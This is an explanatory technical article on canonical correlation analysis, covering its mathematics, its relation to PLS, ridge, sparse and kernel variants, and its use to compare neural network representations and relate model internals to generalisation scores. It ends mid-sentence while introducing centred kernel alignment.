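# Canonical correlation analysis of model internals and generalisation across tasks

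## What does canonical correlation analysis compute?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that relates two sets of measurements on the same cases. It forms a weighted sum of each set, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Hotelling introduced the method in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). One of his motivating examples compared people's scores on mental tests with their physical measurements. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have since used CCA, and from the late 2010s machine-learning researchers have applied it to the internals of neural networks. They do so partly because measurements inside a network may help predict how well it will perform on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

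### Representations and generalisation scores

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for every input. If a researcher runs 10,000 images through a network and records the activations of the 512 neurons in one layer, the result is a matrix with 10,000 rows and 512 columns, which is the layer's representation of those images. Representations are one kind of internals, which include anything a researcher can measure inside a network: activations, attention patterns (the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words), learned parameters, or summaries of these.

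Suppose a researcher trains a language model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. New pairs from MNLI are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the training data. Pairs from a collection that other people built from different texts and by different rules are out-of-distribution (OOD). Accuracy can be high on the new MNLI pairs and much lower on the OOD pairs, because some regularities that help on MNLI do not hold elsewhere.

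A generalisation score is a model's measured performance on data or tasks that differ from those it was trained on, such as its accuracy on the OOD pairs. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports such accuracies for models trained on 128 examples from MNLI or from SNLI, an older collection of the same type. It evaluates each checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) on several OOD test sets, so each checkpoint has several generalisation scores. Ordinary regression handles one outcome at a time, so CCA becomes a candidate when there are several.

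### The problem and its solution

Let $X$ be a matrix with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and $Y$ a matrix with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ must describe the same case. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its mean. CCA then finds the vectors of weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise

$$\operatorname{corr}(Xa,\,Yb).$$

The weighted sums $Xa$ and $Yb$ are the first pair of canonical variates, and their correlation is the first canonical correlation. The entries of $a$ and $b$ are the canonical weights, and each vector is a canonical direction in the space of its measurements. Each later pair of variates maximises the correlation subject to being uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, up to $\min(p, q)$ pairs in total. The correlations are in descending order and lie between 0 and 1, since flipping the sign of one weight vector makes a negative correlation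 positive.

The standard solution takes four steps, which Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, and Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, both set out. It begins with estimates of three covariance matrices from the data: $S_{xx} = X^\top X/(n-1)$ within the first set, $S_{yy} = Y^\top Y/(n-1)$ within the second, and $S_{xy} = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ between them. In these terms

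$$\operatorname{corr}(Xa, Yb) = \frac{a^\top S_{xy}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top S_{xx}\, a}\;\sqrt{b^\top S_{yy}\, b}}.$$

The awkward part is the denominator, which mixes in the correlations inside each set. Whitening removes it. Multiplying $X$ by $S_{xx}^{-1/2}$ gives new columns that all have variance 1 and no correlation with one another, and multiplying $Y$ by $S_{yy}^{-1/2}$ does the same for the second set. What remains is the covariance between the two whitened sets,

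$$M = S_{xx}^{-1/2}\, S_{xy}\, S_{yy}^{-1/2}.$$

In whitened coordinates, the weights are $u = S_{xx}^{1/2}a$ and $v = S_{yy}^{1/2}b$. When both vectors have length 1, the correlation is $u^\top M v$.

The third step is the singular value decomposition $M = U D V^\top$. $U$ and $V$ each have perpendicular columns of length 1, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers (the singular values), largest first. The largest singular value is the greatest value that $u^\top M v$ can take when $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and the first columns of $U$ and $V$ attain it. The singular values are therefore the canonical correlations. The last step transforms the weights back to the original measurements, giving $a_i = S_{xx}^{-1/2}u_i$ and $b_i = S_{yy}^{-1/2}v_i$. The condition on later pairs holds because the covariance between $Xa_i$ and $Xa_j$ equals $u_i^\top u_j$, which is zero for different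 columns of $U$.

Whitening requires inverting the covariance matrices, which is possible only if no column of $X$ or $Y$ is an exact linear combination of the other columns in the same matrix. In practice, each matrix needs more rows than columns. If a matrix has too few rows, researchers first reduce the number of columns or use a regularised variant of the method.

Hotelling also gave a geometric interpretation. Each column of $X$ is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one per row. The weighted sums of the columns of $X$ form a subspace, and those of $Y$ form another. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these two subspaces, starting with the smallest angle. If the subspaces share a line, the first correlation is exactly 1.

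Karakasis and Saad point out that a high canonical correlation shows that two weighted sums agree, but not necessarily that the two sets of measurements have anything concrete in common. Concluding that they do requires a model of how the data were generated. The best-known model, due to Bach and Jordan, assumes that each set is a linear function of the same hidden factors plus its own Gaussian noise. If that assumption holds, the canonical variates estimate the hidden factors, up to a linear change of coordinates.

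### Linear changes and single outcomes

Applying an invertible linear transformation to either set of variables does not change the canonical correlations. Hotelling illustrated this with body measurements. Suppose one researcher records shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head, and another records shoulder height and total height. Each can compute the other's numbers exactly, so both should find the same relation to any other set of variables.

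The same argument works in general, as *Subspace Perspective on Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) shows. If we replace $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, any weighted sum of the new columns, $XAc$, is also a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $Ac$. The converse holds because $A$ has an inverse. The maximisation therefore runs over the same candidates and gives the same pair of variates with the same correlation. In the computation, the change multiplies $M$ by orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), which do not affect its singular values. The weights do change, from $a$ to $A^{-1}a$.

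This invariance is the main reason to use CCA on neural networks. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, observe that no neuron in one network corresponds by construction to any neuron in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron would therefore miss structure that both contain in different coordinates. The drawback is that whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as one along which they vary a great deal. The invariance also does not extend to nonlinear changes.

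If $Y$ has only one column, such as a single generalisation score per model, CCA reduces to ordinary multiple regression. The weight $b$ is then a single number, which rescales the outcome and has no effect on the correlation. CCA therefore only has to find the weighted sum of the columns of $X$ that correlates most strongly with the outcome $y$, and the fitted values of a least-squares regression are that sum. In the algebra, $M$ shrinks to a single column, and transforming its direction back gives weights proportional to $S_{xx}^{-1}s_{xy}$, the formula for regression coefficients. The canonical correlation becomes the multiple correlation coefficient $R$, whose square is the share of variance that the regression explains. Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, use this equivalence to introduce CCA as a generalisation of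 regression to several outcomes.

### Three uses on neural networks

CCA works on any two matrices with matching rows. What a result means depends on what the rows are, which varies across published work on neural networks. In an input-level analysis, each row is an input, and all inputs pass through the same network or pair of networks. In a model-level analysis, each row is a model.

Researchers most often use canonical correlation analysis to compare two representations. Both matrices hold activations for the same inputs, from two layers of one network or from two networks. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), for example, each row corresponds to a token (a word or piece of a word) in its sentence, and the two matrices hold the activations of two language models, or two layers, for that token. A high first correlation means that some weighted sum of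 activations in one matrix rises and falls, over these inputs, with some weighted sum in the other. A mean of 1 over all the correlations is a much stronger result. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), two representations of equal width reach it only if each is a linear transformation of the other. Researchers usually condense the correlations into a single similarity score, and the best-known scores are SVCCA and PWCCA.

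The first correlation alone is weak evidence, because CCA selects the most strongly correlated combination out of very many. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies CCA to features of pairs of language models on matched examples, then repeats the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen coordinates as a check. In the two settings tested, the random coordinates gave first correlations of 0.667 and 0.817, but mean correlations of only 0.222 and 0.233. The mean therefore separated the chosen features from chance much better than the first correlation did.

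A second use of CCA compares a representation with labels. Each row is still an input, but $Y$ now has one column per class, with a 1 in the column for the input's class and 0 elsewhere. *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction* (2022) computes CCA scores of this type for each layer of the 2019 language model RoBERTa on the tasks of the GLUE benchmark. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) notes that, with labels coded this way, CCA yields the same projection of the features as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that finds the directions that best separate classes relative to the spread within them. High correlations therefore show that a linear function of the activations can distinguish classes on these inputs.

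A high first correlation does not show how many classes a representation can tell apart. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) found that the first correlation with phone labels (a phone is a single speech sound) was high in every layer of the networks it examined. The same was true for word labels. The reason is that $b$ can put all its weight on one class, so that $Yb$ only marks whether an input belongs to that class. A direction that separates one distinctive sound from all the others is then enough for a high first correlation, even if the representation confuses the rest.

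Neither of these uses includes a generalisation score in the fit, so researchers need another step to relate the results to performance. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) computes a CCA score for every layer of two speech networks, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, against phone labels and against word labels, then takes the rank correlation across layers between these scores and performance on downstream tasks. For word labels the mean rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the weights that the task-specific systems had learned to place on each layer. This is high for a measure that takes no account of the task. But the correlation compares layers within a given network, so it helps in choosing a layer and doesn't show which of several networks would generalise better.

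In the third, model-level use, each row is a model, $X$ contains measurements of its internals and $Y$ contains its scores on several tasks. With 40 language models, for example, $X$ might have five columns that summarise activations and attention patterns, and $Y$ eight columns of OOD accuracies. A high correlation would show that models with a high value on some weighted sum of internals also tend to have a high value on some weighted sum of scores. Of the three uses, only this one maps internals directly onto scores. If both variates have unit variance, the best linear prediction of a model's score variate is its internals variate multiplied by the canonical correlation.

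The tutorial *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) stresses that CCA is symmetric, so exchanging the two sets gives the same variates and correlations, and neither set is the predictor or the outcome. The word "maps" therefore does not imply a direction of influence here. Only an intervention could show whether changing the internals would change the scores.

No published study appears to have used CCA to relate the internals of language models to a vector of generalisation scores. The design is familiar from neuroscience, where Kessler and Levina apply CCA to brain connectivity and behavioural scores, with one row per person. The model-level analysis has one row per model instead. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) does something similar with language models, comparing several internal metrics of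 21 models with their cross-lingual transfer, or how well performance in one language carries over to others. It uses rank correlations for one metric at a time, whereas CCA would weight all the metrics and all the scores together.

The same study shows why the choice of row matters. An average over languages can hide differences between them, so the study also treats each combination of a model and one of nine non-English languages as a row. This raises the number of rows from 21 to 189, but the nine rows from each model are not independent observations. The study therefore computes a separate correlation within each model and reports the median, along with a pooled correlation that controls for each model's overall level of transfer.

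## How are the internals of many models mapped onto their scores on many tasks?

In a model-level analysis, choosing the models and finding features that mean the same thing in all of them are harder than fitting CCA, which takes seconds once the two matrices are ready.

### Choosing the models

CCA uses only differences between rows, so the population of models limits what a result can be about. The narrowest choice is a set of training runs that differ only in their random seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studies the nine seeds available at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models that share their training data. Neither architecture nor data can explain a difference between two seeds of one size. However, the scores may barely differ. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting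 Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, found that in an older collection of image classifiers, the gap between training and test performance had a variance of about $10^{-5}$ among networks that differed only in seed, compared with $10^{-3}$ among all networks. With so little real variation, measurement error makes up a larger share of what CCA has to fit.

Using checkpoints as rows takes less compute than training many separate models, since one training run supplies many rows. But most quantities inside a network drift steadily during training, and a feature that drifts upwards will correlate with any score that also rises. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints this way in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They related the main direction of each module's weight change to accuracy on reasoning problems, using partial least squares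 (PLS), a close relative of CCA. Some modules gave an $R^2$ close to 1, which would be striking across independent runs, but a shared trend could produce much of it along a single run. Cai and colleagues also intervened by copying only some modules' updates into the base model, and modules with high $R^2$ restored more of the performance than those with low $R^2$.

A researcher can also fine-tune one base model many times on different data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical for large numbers of models because it stores each fine-tune as an adapter, a set of small matrices that encode the change to the base model's weights. *Adapters as Data* (2026) samples from roughly 65,000 adapters for one image generator, each trained to reproduce a different synthetic face. Models made this way share an architecture and pre-training history, but a finding may hold only for models fine-tuned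 from the same base.

Models released by other people are the widest population. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) obtained scores on five tasks for 485 of them. These models vary in size, data, architecture and later training all at once, so a canonical direction fitted to them may measure little more than size.

In most of these populations, some rows come from closely related models. If one seed of a configuration is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test score partly reflects memorisation. Unterthiner and colleagues avoided this by training one seed per configuration. A model-level analysis that includes several seeds, checkpoints or fine-tunes from one source should keep them all on the same side of any split.

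### Finding features that match across models

The obvious features are the raw coordinates: the average activation of each neuron, say, or the value of each weight. They work only if column 17 measures the same thing in every row, and in independently trained networks it does not. As *Convergent Learning* (2015) pointed out, anyone can reorder the units in a layer, reorder their outgoing weights to match, and obtain an equivalent network. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the algebra. Let a layer have weights $W$, biases $b$ and activations $h$, let $W'$ be the weights of the next layer, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which only reorders entries. Replacing $W$ with $PW$ and $b$ with $Pb$ turns the activations into $Ph$. Replacing $W'$ with $W'P^\top$ undoes the change, because

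$$W'P^\top P h = W'h.$$

The outputs are identical. A layer of 512 neurons has $512!$ such orderings, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect one over another.

If neuron 17 responds to negation in one model and to place names in the next, column 17 mixes the two. If the neurons are in random order, the expected value of column 17 for a given model is the average over all the neurons in that model's layer. The 512 columns become 512 noisy estimates of that average, and the differences between neurons become noise.

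CCA's invariance to linear changes of coordinates does not help here, because it covers one transformation applied to every row, and here each row has its own permutation. Morcos and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare two networks because their rows are inputs. Each matrix comes from one network, so its columns keep the same order in every row.

Fine-tunes of one base largely avoid it too, since neuron 17 in each of them started as the same neuron. LoRA, however, stores a weight change $\Delta W$ as a product $BA$, and Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, stress that for any invertible matrix $G$ the pair $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ gives the same product, so two adapters with identical effects can have quite different stored weights. They instead use the singular value decomposition of $\Delta W$, which takes little compute to obtain from the two factors and gives equivalent pairs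 the same description once a convention fixes the signs. In their test of predicting scores on one set of science questions, the two methods that account for the ambiguity reached rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, while the best of three that used the raw factors reached 0.75.

For networks trained independently, the simplest remedy is to summarise the weights in a way that does not depend on their order. Unterthiner and colleagues computed the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights in each of four layers, and did the same for the biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. Their best predictor of accuracy did slightly better with these 56 numbers ($R^2 = 0.984$) than with all 4,970 raw weights (0.970).

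Attention heads need similar treatment because, as Trott notes, a head's position within its layer is usually arbitrary. He measures how strongly each head attends from one token to the token just before it. For head $h$ and a sentence of $T$ tokens this is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The largest average value over all heads describes the model without reference to where that head sits. It is not free of other influences, however. Trott found higher peaks in larger models, and a maximum over more heads tends to be higher anyway, so in a population of mixed sizes this feature would partly stand in for size.

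Aligning the hidden units of different networks keeps more detail. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained small classifiers with ten seeds for each period of a dataset and described every hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights. He then used a matching algorithm to pair the units of each seed's network with those of a common average network, and reordered them to match. For one dataset this left about 2.9 million aligned weights per network and only 350 networks, so he reduced the weights to a few principal components before further analysis. This kind of alignment requires networks of the same shape. It also pairs every unit, including those with no real counterpart, so researchers need to check how good the matches are.

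### Preparing the scores

Models that do well in-distribution tend to do well out-of-distribution (OOD), so scores on different test sets are correlated across models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* treats this as a trivial source of agreement, so it regresses each OOD score on in-distribution performance and correlates the residuals. In a model-level CCA, a researcher can apply the same adjustment to both the internals and the scores to study how they are related beyond ordinary competence. Brain-imaging studies do this too. Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, regressed age, sex, head size, study site and scanner model out of both the brain measurements and the behavioural scores. For neural networks, the natural variables to regress out are in-distribution accuracy, model size and model family. If the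 aim is only to forecast OOD accuracy, removing them would discard useful information.

The last step before fitting is to standardise each column to mean 0 and variance 1. Plain CCA gives the same correlations in any units, so standardising only makes its weights easier to compare. But PLS and the regularised methods depend on units, so without this step a feature could dominate simply because its numbers are large.

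### Two features and two tasks

A small example shows what the fit does with such data. Assume a population of models so large that sampling error is negligible, with two features and two scores, all standardised. The features are uncorrelated. Scores on tasks A and B correlate 0.6. Feature 1 correlates 0.5 with both scores. Feature 2 correlates 0.2 with task A and $-0.2$ with task B. The three matrices are

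$$S_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_{yy} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The features need no whitening. For the scores, it helps to replace A and B with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$ so that the weights form a vector of length 1:

$$s = \frac{A+B}{\sqrt2},\qquad d = \frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}.$$

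These two are uncorrelated. The variance of $s$ is $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$, and the variance of $d$ is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Feature 1 has a covariance of $(0.5+0.5)/\sqrt2 = 0.707$ with $s$ and zero with $d$. Feature 2 has a covariance of $(0.2+0.2)/\sqrt2 = 0.283$ with $d$ and zero with $s$. Each feature is thus related to exactly one combination of scores. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviation of that combination gives the canonical correlations:

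$$\rho_1 = \frac{0.707}{\sqrt{1.6}} = 0.559,\qquad \rho_2 = \frac{0.283}{\sqrt{0.4}} = 0.447.$$

The general recipe gives the same result. Whitening the scores yields

$$M = S_{xy}S_{yy}^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix}0.395&0.395\\0.316&-0.316\end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows are perpendicular and have lengths 0.559 and 0.447, which are therefore its singular values.

PLS skips the whitening and finds weight vectors of length 1 that maximise the covariance $a^\top S_{xy}b$ instead of the correlation. Nakua and colleagues explain that, with standardised data, the form of PLS they use decomposes the matrix of correlations between the two sets, while CCA decomposes the same matrix after adjusting it for the correlations within each set. In the example, PLS finds the same two pairs as CCA but gives them strengths of 0.707 and 0.283.

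| Pair | Covariance (PLS) | Standard deviation of the score combination | Correlation (CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 and the sum | 0.707 | 1.265 | 0.559 |
| Feature 2 and the difference | 0.283 | 0.632 | 0.447 |

The contrast between the tasks is 40 per cent as strong as the shared component under PLS and 80 per cent as strong under CCA. The whole discrepancy comes from the third column. Because the tasks correlate, models vary only half as much in the difference between their two scores as in the sum, and CCA divides out this gap in spread while PLS does not. Feature 1 accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in the sum, and feature 2 for 20 per cent of the variance in the difference. But the difference has much less variance than the sum, so feature 1 accounts for 25 per cent of the total variance in the two scores and feature 2 for only 4 per cent. If each task's accuracy has a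 standard deviation of 10 points across models, a model one standard deviation higher on feature 1 scores on average 5 points higher on both tasks. A model one standard deviation higher on feature 2 scores on average 2 points higher on A and 2 points lower on B.

If the four correlations between features and tasks stay the same, the order of the canonical pairs reverses once the correlation between the tasks exceeds about 0.72. At 0.8, the canonical correlation for the sum falls to 0.527 and that for the difference rises to 0.632, so the difference becomes the first canonical pair. PLS still gives 0.707 and 0.283, because $S_{xy}$ has not changed. If the tasks were uncorrelated, the two methods would agree exactly. This fits earlier work that Nakua and colleagues cite, where CCA and PLS gave the most similar results when correlations within each set were low.

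Measurement error makes low-variance contrasts even riskier. Suppose a tenth of each score's variance is error from a finite test set, and this error is independent between tasks. The error then makes up 6 per cent of the variance in the sum but 25 per cent in the difference.

CCA is still useful when tasks overlap. If eight of ten tasks are near-copies of one another, PLS will give more weight to whatever those eight share because there are eight of them, and CCA will not. CCA suits a researcher who wants to know whether internals relate to any distinct aspect of performance, even a small one, while PLS suits one who cares about the aspects in which models differ most. Reporting the variance of each score combination next to its canonical correlation shows how much models differ on it and how strongly it relates to their internals.

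### Ridge penalties and principal components

Too few rows rule out plain CCA, and nearly redundant columns make it unstable well before that point. Ridge CCA, which Uurtio and colleagues trace to work by Vinod in 1976, adds positive constants to the diagonals of the within-set covariance matrices. The objective becomes

$$\max_{a,b}\; a^\top S_{xy}b \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top(S_{xx}+c_1I)a = 1,\quad b^\top(S_{yy}+c_2I)b = 1.$$

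The constants act like extra variance in every direction. They have little effect on directions that already have high variance, but they prevent a direction with very little variance from getting a high value just because the denominator is tiny. In the two-task example, setting $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ gives values of 0.310 for the shared component and 0.169 for the contrast, so the contrast drops from 80 to 55 per cent of the shared component. As the constants grow, this ratio approaches the 40 per cent of PLS. Ridge CCA therefore covers the range between CCA and PLS, and it is a sensible default when there are many overlapping features.

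Uurtio and colleagues recommend choosing the constants by repeated cross-validation. They split the rows into folds. For each candidate value, they fit the weights on all folds but one and compute the correlation on the remaining fold, then keep the value with the highest average correlation. In a simulation with 60 rows, 70 variables on one side and 10 on the other, they ran five-fold cross-validation 50 times and chose $c_1 = 0.09$. When the rows are models, each family of related models should go into a single fold.

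Another common remedy is to reduce a matrix to its leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and run plain CCA on those. This leaves the retained directions unpenalised and excludes the others. However, principal component analysis takes no account of the other matrix, so it can discard directions that are related to it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), an input-level study, predicted the quantities that a language model expresses about an entity from the model's internal representation of that entity. PLS identified a small set of predictive components, but regression on principal components did not. In the more extreme example above, reducing the two scores to one principal component keeps the sum, which has 80 per cent of the variance, and deletes the contrast before CCA is run. Prior reduction is reasonable when $p$ is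 in the thousands or millions and there are few models, as long as the result does not depend heavily on how many components the researcher keeps.

### Sparse, reduced-rank and kernel methods

Ridge CCA gives nearly every feature some weight, so its results are hard to interpret. Sparse CCA adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It suits a researcher who expects a few features to matter and wants to know which. In *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025) warn that the most popular version, by Witten and colleagues, treats the covariance matrix within each set as diagonal. With standardised columns, this amounts to a sparse form of PLS. In the example, it would start from 0.707 and 0.283, whatever the correlation between the tasks. Wu and colleagues add that treating the matrices as diagonal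 can produce spurious associations when variables depend strongly on one another, as benchmark scores often do.

Their own method estimates one matrix $B$ with a row per feature and a column per task, by minimising

$$\frac12\left\lVert \frac1n XBY^\top - I\right\rVert_F^2 + \rho\sum_{j,k}|B_{jk}|.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $XBY^\top$ measures how well the features of model $i$ match the scores of model $j$. The first term favours a $B$ under which each model's features match its own scores and no other model's, and the second sets most entries of $B$ to zero. A singular value decomposition of $B$, with some rescaling, then gives the canonical directions. The method can handle more features and more tasks than models, but its guarantees assume Gaussian data, independent rows and a relation that involves few variables. Families of related models would violate the assumption of independent rows.

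Reduced-rank regression is the better choice when the goal is to predict the scores. It fits $Y \approx XC$ by least squares, with a limit on the rank of the coefficient matrix $C$. At rank 1, every task depends on the same weighted sum of features, and the tasks differ only in how strongly they depend on it. Unlike CCA, the method treats the scores as outcomes and the internals as predictors, but whitening $Y$ before the regression recovers the canonical directions, a link that Wu and colleagues build on. When $Y is standardised instead of whitened, the regression ranks components by how much score variance they explain. In the example, a rank-1 fit picks feature 1 and explains 25 per cent of the variance, and a rank-2 fit explains 4 percentage points more.

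All the methods so far are linear in the features. Kernel CCA replaces the columns of each matrix with similarities between rows. The variate for a model is then a weighted sum of its similarities to every model in the population, which can fit curved relations that no weighted sum of the original features could. There is some reason to expect such relations. Using the same 56 weight statistics, Unterthiner and colleagues reached an $R^2$ of 0.727 with a nearly linear predictor and 0.984 with boosted decision trees. But kernel CCA needs a penalty even more than linear CCA does. If the similarity matrix has full rank, some choice of weights reproduces any pattern over the $n$ models, so the fitted correlation is 1 even on pure noise. Kernel CCA is also harder to interpret because it gives no weight for each feature. The image-classifier collections held about 30,000 networks each, but with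 a few dozen language models, a linear method with a ridge penalty is safer.

### The nearest published studies

As with language models, limited literature searches found no published study of this exact design on other neural networks, though one may exist.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* comes closest in the scores it predicts, which are for five question-answering tasks. It describes each model by the log-probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed collection of texts under four prompt conditions. These are outputs, however, not internals. The study fits a ridge regression on 388 models and tests it on 97 others. Ridge regression fits separate coefficients for each task, so it does not look for combinations of tasks.

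Other work applies CCA to data whose rows are not different models. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), for example, uses it to relate the activations of a single navigating agent to measurements of the agent's paths. Correlations stayed high across several canonical pairs for the trained agent, while for random networks most fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. Studies that use models as rows usually have a single outcome. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, for example, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) rank models by OOD accuracy.

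Guan's data come closest to the full design. He split a set of Reddit posts into 35 consecutive periods and a set of Yelp reviews into 56, trained ten classifiers on each period, and tested every classifier on all the other periods. Each network has aligned internals and a long vector of generalisation scores. Guan averaged the internals over seeds and segmented each timeline from the weights alone, using a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence into phases. He did not fit the internals and scores together. Classifiers transferred better to periods in their own phase than to periods in other phases, even when comparing pairs of periods equally far apart in time. This advantage remained after controlling for changes in how common each class was, although the phases tracked those changes closely. So in this setting the weights carried information about a whole pattern of scores. A CCA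 on the same data would need a ridge penalty or fewer score columns, because averaging leaves only 35 rows for the Reddit posts and almost as many scores.

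## Does similarity between networks' internals track how well they generalise?

Most published work connecting CCA with generalisation is input-level. Researchers compute a similarity score for two networks' representations, then check whether networks with similar representations also perform similarly.

### From many correlations to one score

Two layers of 512 units have 512 canonical correlations, and the simplest summary is their mean. But CCA whitens the activations, so low-variance directions count as much in that mean as high-variance ones.

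SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies a singular value decomposition to each layer's activations, keeps the directions of highest variance, runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. The score depends on how many directions the researcher keeps, and the average gives each of them equal weight.

Morcos and colleagues argued that averaging canonical correlations with equal weight tends to understate similarity, because networks do not need all the directions in a layer. They compared layers of image classifiers and language models at many points in training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing after performance had levelled off. They then picked the 100 directions that agreed best between an early checkpoint and the halfway point of training, and the 100 that agreed worst. The best 100 stayed stable for the rest of training,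 while the worst 100 quickly became uncorrelated with the layer's later activations. They concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise.

Their remedy, PWCCA, keeps every direction but takes a weighted average. Let $z_j$ be the column of activations for unit $j$ in the first layer, and let $h_i$ be that layer's $i$-th canonical variate, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, z_j\rangle\right|.$$

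The inner product $\langle h_i, z_j\rangle$ is large when unit $j$ varies strongly along the $i$-th variate, so a variate that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets more weight. The weights come from the first layer only, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 units and 2,000 inputs. Some dimensions carried a signal that both layers shared up to a rotation, and the others carried weaker, independent noise. As noise filled more dimensions, the plain mean fell sharply even though the layers still shared the whole signal. PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA came between the two. PWCCA therefore works as intended when the noise is weak and the signal strong, but in a real network a weak direction may also carry something useful.

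### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks that generalise with networks that cannot. They trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and five more on the same photographs with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Both groups reached almost zero training loss, but the second group could do so only by memorising, since shuffled labels contain no rule that applies to new photographs.

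In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later hidden layers, networks trained on true labels (generalising networks) were more similar to one another than were networks trained on shuffled labels (memorising networks). Two memorising networks were as dissimilar as a memorising network and a generalising one, even though the memorising pair had learned identical labels. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) interprets this as a sign that there are many ways to memorise a training set but fewer ways to generalise. At the output layer, networks within each group agreed closely on the training images, where they all give the same answers. On test images, only the generalising networks still agreed.

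In their second experiment, Morcos and colleagues multiplied the width of every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7, trained five networks at each width, and measured the PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) between networks of the same width. Wider networks were more alike and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and distance was $-0.96$. Since the distances came from training images, they suggested that the distances might predict test accuracy without held-out data.

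That correlation is limited evidence that similarity tracks generalisation. The experiment varied width, which affects both quantities, so the correlation could be this strong even if similarity were unrelated to accuracy among networks of the same width. The distance also describes a group of five networks as a whole, so it cannot be used to tell which of them generalises best. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not test generalisation to images from other sources.

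A third experiment in the same paper shows that networks' representations can differ greatly without large differences in performance. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and a range of learning rates, the PWCCA distances formed five clusters that matched the learning rates. One cluster was very unlike the other four, yet many of the networks had similar test accuracy.

### Too many units for the number of inputs

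If two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, weighted sums of either layer's units can in general reproduce any centred pattern of values over the inputs. The two subspaces that CCA compares are then identical, and every canonical correlation is 1, whatever the networks have learned.

No other formula avoids this as long as the score stays the same under every invertible linear transformation. With that many units, some such transformation turns almost any representation into almost any other of the same width, so an invariant score must give all pairs the same value. The problem also starts before the units outnumber the inputs. With 800 inputs, centred patterns fill 799 dimensions, and two 512-dimensional subspaces of that space must overlap in at least 225 dimensions. At least 225 of the 512 correlations are then exactly 1, even for unrelated networks. (A model-level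 CCA with few models runs into the same arithmetic.)

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) could not compute PWCCA for their image classifiers because the layers had more units than there were inputs. Morcos and colleagues had far fewer columns, one per filter, because they averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image.

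Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives up part of the invariance. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019. For centred representations $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, the linear version is

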